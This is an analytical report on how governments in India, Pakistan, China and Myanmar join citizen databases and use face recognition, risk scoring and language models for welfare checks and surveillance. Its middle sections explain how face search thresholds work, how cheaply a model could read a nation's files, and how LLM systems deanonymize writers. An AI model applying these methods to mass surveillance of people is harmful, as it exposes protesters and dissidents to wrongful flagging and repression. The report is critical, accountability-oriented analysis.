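The northern state of Haryana gives each family a number and keeps one file for the household, under a scheme called Parivar Pehchan Patra (family identity card). The state says verified data will stop people losing benefits because of misspelt names and wrong addresses. ThePrint reports that the state also says services will become "paperless" and "faceless".

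Some residents benefit from joined records. Haryana's official procedure for old-age pensions, the Citizen Resource Information Department's *SOP for proactive service delivery of Old Age Samman Allowance* (2022), requires the department to search the database on the first of each month for people who will turn 60 within three months. The state can then offer them a pension without waiting for them to apply.

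The same file also lets the state work out who is too well off for help. Haryana's then chief minister, Manohar Lal, explained in a written answer to the state assembly, *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), how the state checks a family's declared income. It looks at three years of tax returns, the state payroll and pension lists, industrial wages and payments to farmers for their crops. It also estimates income from the family's electricity use. A local committee of a government employee, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student also makes estimates, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" combines the five estimates into one figure. He did not explain the phrase. A family can challenge the result online.

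Haryana stopped the ration cards of 960,235 families in December 2022 after such checks, and had reissued 130,068, or 14%, by the time of his answer. Many of the other families may have been over the income limit. The pension figures look worse. A second answer, also titled *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), reports that the state stopped 104,655 pensions in about two years because of the family database and restored 67,614, almost two in three, after rechecking.

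One district, Yamunanagar, accounts for much of this. It stopped 35,535 pensions in 2022–23 and restored 32,741, while the other 21 districts together stopped about 18,000 that year. A single faulty batch of data would produce that pattern, though the answer doesn't include a cause. Without Yamunanagar, the share restored over the two years is 50%, still very high for a system meant to find people who don't qualify. Manohar Lal said the state had relied on information from the pensioners themselves. In the ration-card answer, he also gave a much lower count, 21,034 pensions withheld since May 2022, so the number of people affected is uncertain too.

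Some residents found that official records listed them as dead. Magzter's *ONE ID MANY BENEFITS* recounts that Navin Kumar learnt this when he registered for the scheme. After his father died in 2018, an office had made out the death certificate in Kumar's name. The Tribune reported that Mahavir Singh, 73, lost his pension because the family database listed him as dead, and that the state had approved a married father of two for a pension for unmarried people. Better matching would not have helped Kumar, because the false certificate was linked to the right man. A mistake in a certificate held by one office causes trouble only there, but once every scheme checks the same file, it can stop someone's pension and rations at the same time.

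Residents may also have to get mistakes fixed themselves. Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026) reports that the present chief minister, Nayab Singh Saini, told the assembly in February 2026 that the state had found discrepancies in nearly 130,000 pension cases but was still paying those pensions while it checked them. In June, Punjab Kesari (2026), a Hindi newspaper, warned pensioners that they would lose their pension unless they got their date of birth in the database verified within 30 days.

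### Delhi's platform is still mostly a plan

Delhi's Unified Citizen Data Platform would join databases across departments. The government wants a single record of everyone who receives benefits, without duplicates. The platform isn't running yet, so it has no record of errors. The IT department plans to put the project out to tender in December 2026 and go live the following April, according to Hindustan Times' *Unified data hub to streamline welfare delivery to launch in April 2027* (2026).

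The November notification makes Aadhaar checks on the platform voluntary. Business Standard's *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026) reports that the department must ask for consent and may not deny a service to anyone who refuses. These safeguards are real, but the permitted purposes include "good governance", "ease of living" and the "spread of knowledge", which together could cover almost any government project.

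In August Delhi told departments to link an Aadhaar number to every beneficiary, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026). Departments must also keep the numbers in an encrypted vault, either their own or a common one that the IT department manages. A department that chooses the common vault can't delete the numbers it puts there. Encryption protects residents against thieves and careless staff, but less so against the IT department, which manages the common vault and also leads the citizen-data project.

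This weakens the promise that Aadhaar will be voluntary. A woman may show her driving licence instead of giving a fingerprint, but if the pension office has already added her Aadhaar number to its list, the platform could still use that number to join her files. The notification, as reported, governs how officials check her identity but does not specify which numbers they may use to join records afterwards.

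Delhi also has related projects at an earlier stage. It signed an agreement to make its administrative data "AI-ready" with EkStep, a foundation whose founders include Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman (Rediff, *Delhi Government Collaborates With EkStep Foundation To Make Administrative Data AI-Ready*, 2026). It is considering a family database like Haryana's, which would record births, deaths, marriages and changes of address (Hindustan Times, *Member details, Aadhaar link likely*, 2026). In late October officials were still drafting the general policy on how departments may share and protect data (Hindustan Times, *Delhi govt working to formulate policy to strengthen data management*, 2026). Unless they finish it soon, companies will be bidding to build the hub before officials have settled the rules for using it.

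### Pakistan's exchange

Pakistan can join most of these records without probabilistic matching because its citizens already use one 13-digit identity card number with banks, phone companies and government offices. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Pakistan links academic records to digital ID, expands biometric enrollment* that in October 2026 NADRA connected academic records to Pak ID, its digital identity service. This can save graduates a trip to have a degree certified. It also adds a person's education to a register that already records their face and relatives.

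The government's larger plan is a data exchange, in which each department keeps its own records and answers electronic queries from others. A benefits office could ask the tax authority about one applicant without holding everyone's tax file. In a hub like Delhi's, departments copy their records into one place. The 2021 ordinance that required other bodies to hand their data to NADRA was closer to the hub model.

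A data exchange limits officials only if the department that holds the data can refuse a query, or at least see who is asking and why. If the department must answer automatically, a user with wide enough access can assemble much the same file one query at a time. The permissions therefore matter more than where the records are stored, and Pakistan has not yet shown how it will set them.

### Platforms for police and intelligence agencies

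India's home ministry conceived NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, after gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008. It reasoned that clues to such plots are scattered among agencies that don't share information. NATGRID gives central intelligence and investigating agencies a single way to search travel, immigration, banking, tax and phone records. These records are filed under passport, tax and phone numbers, so no single identifier links them all. The agencies now use NATGRID, after years of delay. Much less is known about its mistakes than about Haryana's, partly because the government exempted it from most of the freedom-of-information law in 2011. Unlike a pensioner whose payments stop, someone mistaken for a suspect through NATGRID may never find out that anything is wrong.

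The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, also flags people for the police to investigate. Human Rights Watch analysed a copy of its phone app in 2019. The platform links records to a person's national identity card number and combines checkpoint scans, camera footage and phone data with details that officials type in, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. Police and local officials can use it to look people up and receive instructions to investigate them. The government presents it as a tool against terrorism.

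The platform's best-documented fault is that it flagged people to the police for lawful acts, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or carrying a phone registered in someone else's name. It would have flagged the same people even if it had matched every record correctly.

China can also draw on company records. Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, cites laws of 2017 and 2021 that oblige firms to cooperate with the intelligence services. He also points to "city brains", which combine streams of data from across a city. Weber disputes some observers' view that China's control rests mainly on its police and informers, because other autocracies have had plenty of both. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, while China a decade ago had slightly more than one uniformed officer for every 700. These figures compare secret police with ordinary police, so they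 can't show how much labour the technology saves. The Xinjiang platform needed a lot of labour, because officials went from house to house to collect the details and typed them in by hand.

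## What AI adds to face search, scoring and the reading of files

Much of what the platforms in Telangana, Haryana and Xinjiang do needs no AI. An ordinary database can instantly retrieve a person's file from an identity number, or list everyone who fits a rule such as "owns a car and draws subsidised food". But it can't find a stranger's file from a photograph, weigh many weak clues about one person, or work out what a letter of complaint is about. AI can now do all of these to some degree, though some extend a state's reach far more than others.

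### From a photograph to a list of names

In the past, a police officer with a photograph of an unknown man had to show it around or leaf through albums. A register of the whole population was no help, because officials could search it only by name or number, and the officer had neither.

Face-search software first finds the face, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the result into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called a vector. No single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Engineers train the network on millions of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people do not. To compare two faces, the software usually calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and close to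 0 if they are unrelated. To search a database, it scores the new vector against every stored one and sorts the results.

Someone has to set a threshold for face matching, as with other matching software. Grother writes in slides on NIST's face tests that the system's owner sets it "to implement a policy". The slides compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two products from 2014 failed to match them. Products from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that photographs of two strangers would reach less than once in two million comparisons. One of the failed matches scored 0.562 and one of the strong matches only 0.4118, because each company uses its own scale. A score is therefore meaningless until somebody has measured how often photographs of strangers reach it on that product.

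Police can also search without a threshold. The software then returns the closest faces on file, perhaps twenty of them, and an examiner decides whether any is the right one. NIST (2021) calls this "investigation", as opposed to "identification", in which the software returns only faces that score above a set level. A search without a threshold produces candidates even when the person in the photograph is not in the database, in which case everyone on the list is innocent. A bigger database makes this more dangerous, because the closest stranger among a billion people looks more like the suspect than the closest among a thousand.

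### How often face search is wrong

NIST measures two kinds of error. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that fail to find someone who is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone. Either rate can always be lowered by letting the other rise, so a false negative rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

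The best products make very few errors on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for software from the Japanese company NEC, with one false alarm per thousand searches. The miss rate is probably lower now. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned competitor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest test, which searches for a face among 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

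Those rates depend heavily on the pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. When NIST removed stray images from its test set, such as profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person, every product's miss rate fell. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* also stresses how much results vary by product and type of image. At the same false-alarm rate as NEC's, the UIDAI researchers' face software missed nearly two-thirds of the duplicates in its test. The two tests used different software, photographs and databases, so finding out how well a police system works requires testing that system on its own cameras.

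### Delhi's cameras at the 2026 protests

In May 2026 the Indian authorities voided the results of NEET, the national entrance exam for medical schools, because the paper had leaked. Students led by the Cockroach Janta Party began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, to demand the education minister's resignation. The group is satirical, and its name mocks both the ruling party and a judge's remark about unemployed young people.

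BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* describes a police van called Ikshana at the protest site, with eight cameras on a telescopic mast and equipment inside that recognises faces live, reads number plates and measures crowd density. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) also reports a permanent surveillance tower, drones, hired photographers and at least one officer in camera-equipped smart glasses. After protesters clashed with police on a march towards parliament on 20 July, the police added four face-recognition units at the site's entrances and exits. The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that these units were connected to the police's own database and that officers monitored the results live.

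An independent journalist filmed the officers' screen inside the van on 23 July. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (2026), the screen appears to show faces from the cameras, each with a name, a matching photograph and a match probability. A number-based lookup could not have produced these matches, because nobody in the crowd had handed over a card.

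The police told the Supreme Court in August that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. In their affidavit, summarised by Jain (2026) in *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*, they call the deployment proportionate and deny that the software profiles everyone present. They also say they take no action on a face match alone, because officers first check in the field whether the person was there. Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, adds that 92 of the people identified were linked to more than ten cases each. Roy also reports that the police said they held these people's biometrics lawfully, in national crime records, and nothing in this account involves Aadhaar.

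Dawn's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* reports that Aishe Ghosh, a student activist, asked the Delhi High Court to declare mass surveillance of protesters unconstitutional, have the data destroyed and order guidelines for the future. India has no law on how police may use face recognition. Thapliyal (2026), in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*, reports the central government's answer that "every protest is videographed". The High Court suggested on 28 July that Ghosh file a fresh petition.

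A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, went straight to the Supreme Court with *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026), in which he objects to the use of face recognition on people at a peaceful assembly. The court agreed on 13 August to hear him, and CarbonCopy's *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests* (2026) reports that the court joined his case to Ghosh's. His lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, says private companies are processing the material. At a hearing on 18 August, the chief justice suggested letting a committee give its opinion first (LiveLaw, 2026). The petition is still pending.

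Guruswamy told the court at that hearing that the police "collect all pictures". The government's lawyer said that face recognition captures only "hardened criminals". But to find out whether a student is in the criminal database, the software has to turn her face into a vector and compare it with those on file, just as it does for a wanted murderer. It can then delete the vector, so the police's statement that they keep no profile of her may be true. Deletion is optional, however, and the video of the crowd remains, so the police could search it later against a different list.

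### What the 25 prisoners reveal

A newspaper checked police, jail and court records for 205 of the 2,873 people. At least 25 of the 205 (12%) were in Delhi's prisons when the system placed them at the protest, according to a summary in Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*. This rate may not apply to everyone on the list, because the 205 had all faced charges of murder, attempted murder, rape or child sexual abuse, and people facing such charges are more likely to be in jail than people accused of minor crimes such as shoplifting.

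The true share of wrong matches among the 205 may well be higher, because jail records expose a false match only when the person named is a prisoner. If false matches fall on prisoners and free people alike, the share of wrong matches is 12% (25 of 205) divided by the share of people on file who are in jail. If half of the people on file are in jail, about 24% of the matches were wrong, and if a quarter are, about 49% were. Nobody has published the actual share in jail. Random errors would also name some prisoners, so the 25 cases alone do not establish Civilsdaily's claim that the cause was a failure of the database and the matching. Still, the police should explain why the system flagged 21 of the 25 on a single day, 25 July.

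The threshold may be part of the problem. Deccan Herald, citing police replies to information requests in 2022, reports that Delhi's police treat a score above 80% as a positive match and then investigate further. They call a match with a lower score a "false positive" but may still pursue it if other evidence supports it. As the Lennon photographs show, a score of 80% on one company's scale doesn't mean an 80% chance that the match is correct. The police have not published how often the wrong person reaches that score on their system.

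The list also looks broader than the police describe. They said in their affidavit that the system holds only people accused of serious offences, but 1,884 of the 2,873 people on the list fall into a residual category of other offences. NDTV, citing unnamed sources, puts the number with serious criminal records at 989, which equals the remainder. The affidavit doesn't specify who was convicted and who was only accused.

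On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the criminal cases that police across the country had opened over the protests, with one exception. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs* reports that Delhi's police may pursue a single case against the 2,873. The Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* quotes the chief justice as calling the order a "healing balm" for protesters. But a face match now decides whether the people on the list are still exposed to prosecution. The police had told the court that verification was still pending, so they can hardly claim that a match has no consequences until someone has verified it.

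The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* found that Delhi police arrested some people after the 2020 riots solely on the basis of face recognition, without solid supporting evidence.

### Ten thousand organisers among 100 million adults

Officials have long scored people without AI. A clerk can give an applicant two points for a missed payment and three for a criminal record, and a spreadsheet can do the same for a whole country. Machine learning replaces the clerk's guesses with weights calculated from past cases. It can use hundreds of details and find combinations that no official would have thought to look for. This works well for tasks like detecting card fraud, where banks see many confirmed cases and soon find out whether a suspicion was right.

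Political organisers are much harder to predict, because there are so few of them. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 10,000 organise protests. A test correctly flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented and optimistic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |

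The test flags just over a million people, and about one in 102 of them is an organiser. In general, if a share b of the population are organisers, and the test flags an organiser with probability s and anyone else with probability f, the chance that a flagged person is an organiser is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b is one in 10,000, even a small f can make most flags wrong. For half of the flagged people to be organisers, the state would have to cut f from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

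A second test could help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, running it on everyone flagged would leave 9,801 organisers and 9,999 others. But a second test usually draws on the same files, so if the first test flagged a man because he shares a phone with his brother, the second probably will too. The state also has to train the test on organisers it already knows about. A model trained on arrest records picks out the kind of person the police arrest, which may be a poor guide to who will organise the next protest.

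Such a score is nearly useless to fair-minded police as grounds for acting against anyone. A judge who approved a search of every flagged home would be wrong 99 times in a hundred. If each case took an officer one day to investigate, clearing the list would take about 4,000 working years. The score does have some value as a first filter, because it raises the odds of being right from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. An honest force could use it to decide whose file to read next, provided officers read the file before acting against the person.

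### Why a ruler may accept the false alarms

A ruler who wants to frighten people out of protesting can use a system even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent. In the example, anyone who organises a protest has a 99% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for anyone who stays at home. That difference is a strong reason to stay at home. The million errors matter greatly to the people wrongly flagged, but each person deciding whether to organise considers only their own odds.

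Responding to a flag can also take little effort. Instead of putting a million people on trial, a ruler may only need to send them a warning text message or question them for an extra hour at a checkpoint like those soldiers run in Myanmar. People who wonder what they did to deserve this will tell their friends.

Delhi's police say openly that they want to deter some people. An officer told The Week (2026) that the face-recognition system "acts as a strong deterrent", referring to criminals who might misuse the protest. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who went to the protest regularly, told Inzamam and Kar that he always felt watched and that the police at metro stations "made sure that we saw them". Much of what he described was simply large numbers of officers standing around.

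Inaccurate scores can frighten people into obedience only if the disobedient are clearly more likely to be flagged than the obedient. If a test flags half of an ethnic minority whatever they do, keeping quiet no longer protects them, and they have less to lose by disobeying. If a million people have a grievance, their families may share it. Fear may discourage plots in general, but a ruler who needs to stop a particular plot still has to pick out the right people from the list. At Jantar Mantar, surveillance didn't frighten enough people to end the protest, which stopped only after the education minister resigned. Some students may have stayed away because of the cameras, but nobody has counted them.

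### Reading 1.4 billion files

A database can count how many people in a district filed complaints last year, but it can't identify which of them blame the governor. A keyword search helps, but a search for "strike" also returns hunger strikes and lightning strikes, and it misses a letter saying that nobody at the mill will turn up on Monday. People used to have to read the letters to find ones like that.

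Having officers read the files was expensive. If a state keeps one file for each of 1.4 billion people and an officer can read 50 a day, reading them all once in a year of 250 working days would take 112,000 officers. At a salary of $3,000 a year, which is low even for a clerk in a poor country, they would cost $336 million. They would also all know what the government was looking for.

A language model processes text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If the average file holds 5,000 tokens, the whole collection comes to 7 trillion. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at five cents per million tokens read and forty cents per million written. At those rates, the model could read every file for $350,000 and write a 200-token summary of each for another $112,000.

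The cost has probably fallen a good deal since then. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. If the cost of reading files followed the same trend, the $462,000 job would cost around $15,000 by December 2026. However, case files differ from test questions, and text in Indian scripts often takes more tokens than the same text in English. A government that wanted a much better model might also pay fifty times the price of the small one, but reading everything once would still cost about $17.5 million, which is little for a state.

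The million people flagged in the organiser example have about 5 billion tokens of files between them, which GPT-5 nano could read for about $250. That follow-up used to need 4,000 working years, so the weak first filter becomes more useful once a model can do it, though the model could still find only what somebody had written down.

Using AI to read files saves the most labour of the three uses. It replaces a hundred thousand human readers, who could have skipped a page or warned a relative, with a model that a few dozen engineers could run.

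### Governments and contractors that have tried it

Nobody outside China knows how much its police use language models to read files, but several documents suggest that China is developing models for similar work. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of text meant to teach a language model to find politically sensitive material. The examples included a businessman's complaint about police officers shaking down entrepreneurs, which a keyword filter would struggle to classify. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research body part-funded by Australia's defence department, wrote in *The party's AI* (2025) that Chinese institutions are building language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor opinion. Such models would reduce the state's need for trusted officers who read Uyghur.

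OpenAI reported in February 2025 that some accounts had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that would collect posts about protests in Western countries and pass them to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it reported that another user had asked for help drafting a proposal for a "warning model" that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI banned the accounts. It could not confirm that any government had received the tools, and the second user asked for help only with a proposal, not with a working system. The reports are good evidence of demand, but they don't show how common such work is, because OpenAI sees only people careless enough to do it on an American company's service, and it chooses which cases to publish.

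An ordinary database can also compare bookings with police records if both contain an identity card number. ChatGPT was useful there for the paperwork.

In the United States, the argument has been about data the government can buy. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was supplying the Pentagon and refused to drop its bans on using the models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that American agencies can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called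 illegal, and wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as surveillance. If the law doesn't treat buying and analysing a data broker's records as surveillance, a department could promise never to break the law and still do what Amodei described. The Pentagon also had a serious argument that a private company has a good deal of power if it decides which lawful things an elected government may do, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Neither side published evidence that the Pentagon had actually used Claude on bulk data about Americans.

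A ruler may need help from AI suppliers as well as from clerks, and a supplier can refuse just as a clerk can lose a file. Such a refusal is a weak constraint where substitutes exist. OpenAI concluded that the protest-monitoring tool probably ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and no company can withdraw a model from a user who already has a copy.

### Putting names to anonymous writers

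Language models can also work out who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in three stages. A model first reads everything an anonymous account has posted and extracts clues, such as a job, a city or a taste in films. The system turns the clues into a vector and searches for the most similar known profiles, much as face search does. A model then reasons through the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit.

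The researchers tested the system on cases where they already knew the correct matches. They matched accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to profiles on the professional network LinkedIn, and matched users across film discussions on Reddit. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. At best, the system found 68% of the people sought, with nine in ten of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy. In a separate test, an agent with internet access did work that would have taken a human investigator hours.

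*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tested a dataset of interviews with 1,250 professionals about their work with AI, which Anthropic had published after trying to remove identifying details. Using ordinary models with web search, the paper linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, and so to their authors. Scientists are easier to identify than most people, such as a factory worker who complains about his foreman, because they describe work that they have also published under their own names.

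These results don't apply directly to a national register. Finding one person among 1.4 billion is much harder than finding one among the smaller sets of candidates in the tests, because false matches increase with the number of people searched. In many cases, a state could identify a writer more easily without AI. Where the law ties every SIM card to an identity number and the platform hands over the phone number behind an account, officials can look up the name. Models matter more when the platform is abroad and won't cooperate, or when the writer used a borrowed phone. Officials could then, for the first time, try to name thousands of such writers without assigning an investigator to each.

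### Bad files and misread ones

A model can only work with what is in the file. Navin Kumar, the man in Haryana whom the records listed as dead, had a death certificate in his name, so a model's summary of his file would have included his death and quoted the certificate accurately. In Telangana, a program added a stranger's car to the file of Bismillah Bee's family. A model's summary of that file might include a fluent explanation of how the family could afford the car. A junior official could find a confident summary harder to overrule than a bare entry saying "vehicle: yes".

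Models also misread accurate files. They take sarcasm literally, confuse a complainant with the person she complains about, and sometimes add details that aren't there. A model that got one file in a hundred wrong would misjudge 14 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. Officials could ask the model to quote the passage behind each judgement and have someone check it, which would catch many invented details. But if the model flagged 1% of the files, an officer checking 50 a day would need 1,120 working years to review them. The state would have to either hire the reviewers it had hoped to do without or leave the errors uncorrected.

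## Arrests, blocked cards and lost benefits

A false match or a misread file harms people only when somebody acts on it. A state needs a willing police officer in the right place to arrest a person, but it may need only to change an entry in a register to close her bank account.

### Myanmar's checkpoints

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, many teachers, medical staff and civil servants walked out in protest, forming the Civil Disobedience Movement. The army now uses the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) to look for them and others. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, describes the PSMS as software on computers at checkpoints, hotels and other public places.

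*Electronic oppression* (2025), from the independent news magazine Frontier Myanmar, describes one such check. Mee Mee, a medical student who had joined the strike, was on a bus to Mawlamyine on 2 May 2025 when it reached a checkpoint. A policeman was entering details from passengers' identity cards into a tablet. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so he picked young men and women from regions where the resistance is strong. Nobody on the bus had any trouble that evening.

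For the system to lead to an arrest, an official must put the person on a wanted list, a policeman must pick her out and enter her details, and somebody must detain her. Some of these people take bribes. Brokers with contacts in the administration will look a person up for 70,000 kyat, about $16, and a striking teacher who paid one learnt that his record had no mark against it. In Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025), a driver says that soldiers nearly arrested a teacher travelling with him and that she paid to get away. Others do less than they could. In BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, a striking official says that an immigration officer at the Tachileik border bridge entered his number, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and turned him back without arresting him.

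The figure most often quoted for the system is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025. Frontier Myanmar traces it to a local news report about police in one region, Mandalay, though human rights groups usually present it as the total for the whole system. That would be about 22 arrests a day in Mandalay, and the national total is presumably higher. The 1,657 included alleged deserters and people the police called common criminals, so the figure isn't a count of dissidents. It is also unclear how many travellers the police checked, or how many of the 1,657 they would have caught without the system.

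Claims about the size of the register also need correcting. According to Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, a commentary by a researcher at a Singapore institute, the regime declared by late 2023 that it had digitised over 52 million biometric identity records, nearly one for every resident. Frontier Myanmar reports that these were old paper records that clerks had typed into computers. An immigration officer said the clerks "often had to guess what was written". In a separate effort, the regime has been scanning fingerprints, faces and irises. DVB's *Biometric data collected for 'e-ID' system*, a bulletin that appears to date from 2023, reports the regime's claim to have scanned seven million people. By mid-2025, the number was still known only to be in the millions.

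### Does Myanmar's system run on AI?

Human Rights Myanmar says the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS) can identify a person from a picture of the face alone. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were in practice only checking personal details by hand against the digitised database.

The eyewitness accounts support the magazine. The policeman at Mee Mee's checkpoint worked from identity cards, soldiers in Mon State looked up a young man's identity number on their phones, and the officer at Tachileik entered a number. The checks had changed little by November 2026. A Burmese-language report by DVB that month describes soldiers, police and immigration officers entering homes in Yangon and comparing identity cards and household lists with data on a tablet. They also photographed everyone in the house. Officials could run those photographs through a face search later,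 but the report mentions them only typing in personal details.

The campaigners' evidence is weaker than their conclusions. *Myanmar’s repressive use of AI to counter “terrorism”* (2025), Human Rights Myanmar's submission to the UN, attributes the 1,657 arrests to "AI-powered targeting technology", but its table of what AI does in each database is headed "potential" functionality. Better evidence is hard to get because anyone who builds or runs the system risks prosecution for talking about it. Fulcrum quotes a security specialist who thought automated matches of names, numbers and faces had supported the arrests. But the same article reports that the system is not yet fully integrated and that the authorities still rely heavily on watchlists they compile by hand, aimed mainly at some 50,000 people. *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* (Mint and Bamrungchok,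 2026) mentions reports of iris scans at checkpoints but acknowledges that the system's full impact is hard to measure.

Most of the arrests in 2025 therefore probably needed only a wanted list, an identity number and a data connection. It is worrying that a poor government fighting a civil war could do this without advanced technology. Reliable face recognition would still make a difference, because the policeman could check everyone on the bus instead of picking a few passengers, and nobody would avoid a check because he hadn't picked them.

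A striker in Myanmar may be able to get through a checkpoint with someone else's card, but at the passport office a search of stored fingerprints or faces can already reveal that she has a record under another name. Biometric Update's *India pledges support for Myanmar digital ID pilot* reports a claim by Wai Phyo Mint, of the digital-rights group Access Now, that such searches stopped strikers who tried to leave the country under false identities. The immigration ministry says the identity system is meant to manage personal information securely, not for surveillance.

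The army has since found more uses for PSMS. EngageMedia's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026) reports that between February and April officials ordered a revision of the watchlists, tightened airport checks, and screened people who planned to visit Win Myint, the deposed president, after his release. They also checked people whose bank accounts had been closed, which led to more arrests. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026), from the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, links the army's surveillance to a rise in targeted arrests. The army was also raiding homes at night and watching social media, so it is hard to tell how much PSMS contributed.

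### Blocked identity cards in Pakistan

NADRA blocks a woman's identity card by changing the status of her number. Any bank, phone company or passport office that then checks the number has to turn her away. She generally can't open an account, register a SIM card, renew a passport or complete a property sale. Even a clerk who sympathizes with her can't approve the application, and he probably doesn't know why NADRA blocked the card.

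The interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, told the Senate in February 2026 that the authorities had blocked 195,110 cards from 2023 to 2025 and that 148,694 of them remained blocked, according to The News' *Senate told...: 195,110 CNICs impounded in 3 years, 46,416 revoked* (2026). The 46,416 in the headline is the difference between the two numbers, so it seems to count blocks that NADRA lifted, not additional cards it cancelled. Dunya News, a broadcaster, reports from the same answer that NADRA blocked 130,885 of the cards under section 18 of its ordinance and the other 64,225 on the orders of courts. It also gives a breakdown by region, which looks very uneven once it is divided by the populations in the 2023 census:

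| Region | Cards blocked, 2023–25 | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Islamabad | 5,731 | 243 |
| Balochistan | 34,990 | 235 |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 72,703 | 178 |
| Sindh | 49,666 | 89 |
| Punjab | 29,852 | 23 |

A resident of Balochistan was about ten times as likely to have a blocked card as a resident of Punjab. Balochistan and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa border Afghanistan, and most of NADRA's stated reasons for blocking cards concern Afghans. A NADRA official quoted by Dawn said that some refugee families had taken money to go home, then returned and obtained Pakistani cards, and that some cardholders also kept Afghan passports. Arab News reported that NADRA cancelled more than 18,000 cards in late 2023, while the government was expelling Afghans without papers.

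NADRA has since automated part of this work. Its software looks for oddities in the family tree NADRA holds for each citizen, and Daily Times' *NADRA detects over 250,000 fake CNICs, introduces online facility* (2025) reports that it found more than 250,000 suspected fakes. Agents had sold Afghans places in Pakistani families, often without the families knowing. According to The Truth International's *NADRA launches automatic blocking of fake CNICs in nationwide crackdown*, NADRA automatically blocks the cards that the software identifies and tells their holders to come to an office for verification. An official therefore looks at the case only after the person has lost the use of the card. Selling false identities is a crime, and NADRA has good reason to look for it, but an unusual family tree can also come from an adoption, a second marriage or a clerk's mistake.

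The official numbers are inconsistent. Naqvi gave the National Assembly a three-year total of 85,342 cards, less than half the figure he had given the Senate two months earlier (The News' *Over 85,000 CNICs impounded in 3 years* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *More than 71,000 CNICs blocked in five years across country* (2024) gave an earlier count of 71,459 cards in five years. If that count and the Senate's covered the same kinds of block, at least 123,000 cards must have been blocked in about a year, which would fit the arrival of the new software but not the figure given to the National Assembly. Either parliament has received wrong numbers or the ministry counts blocks in several ways without explaining them.

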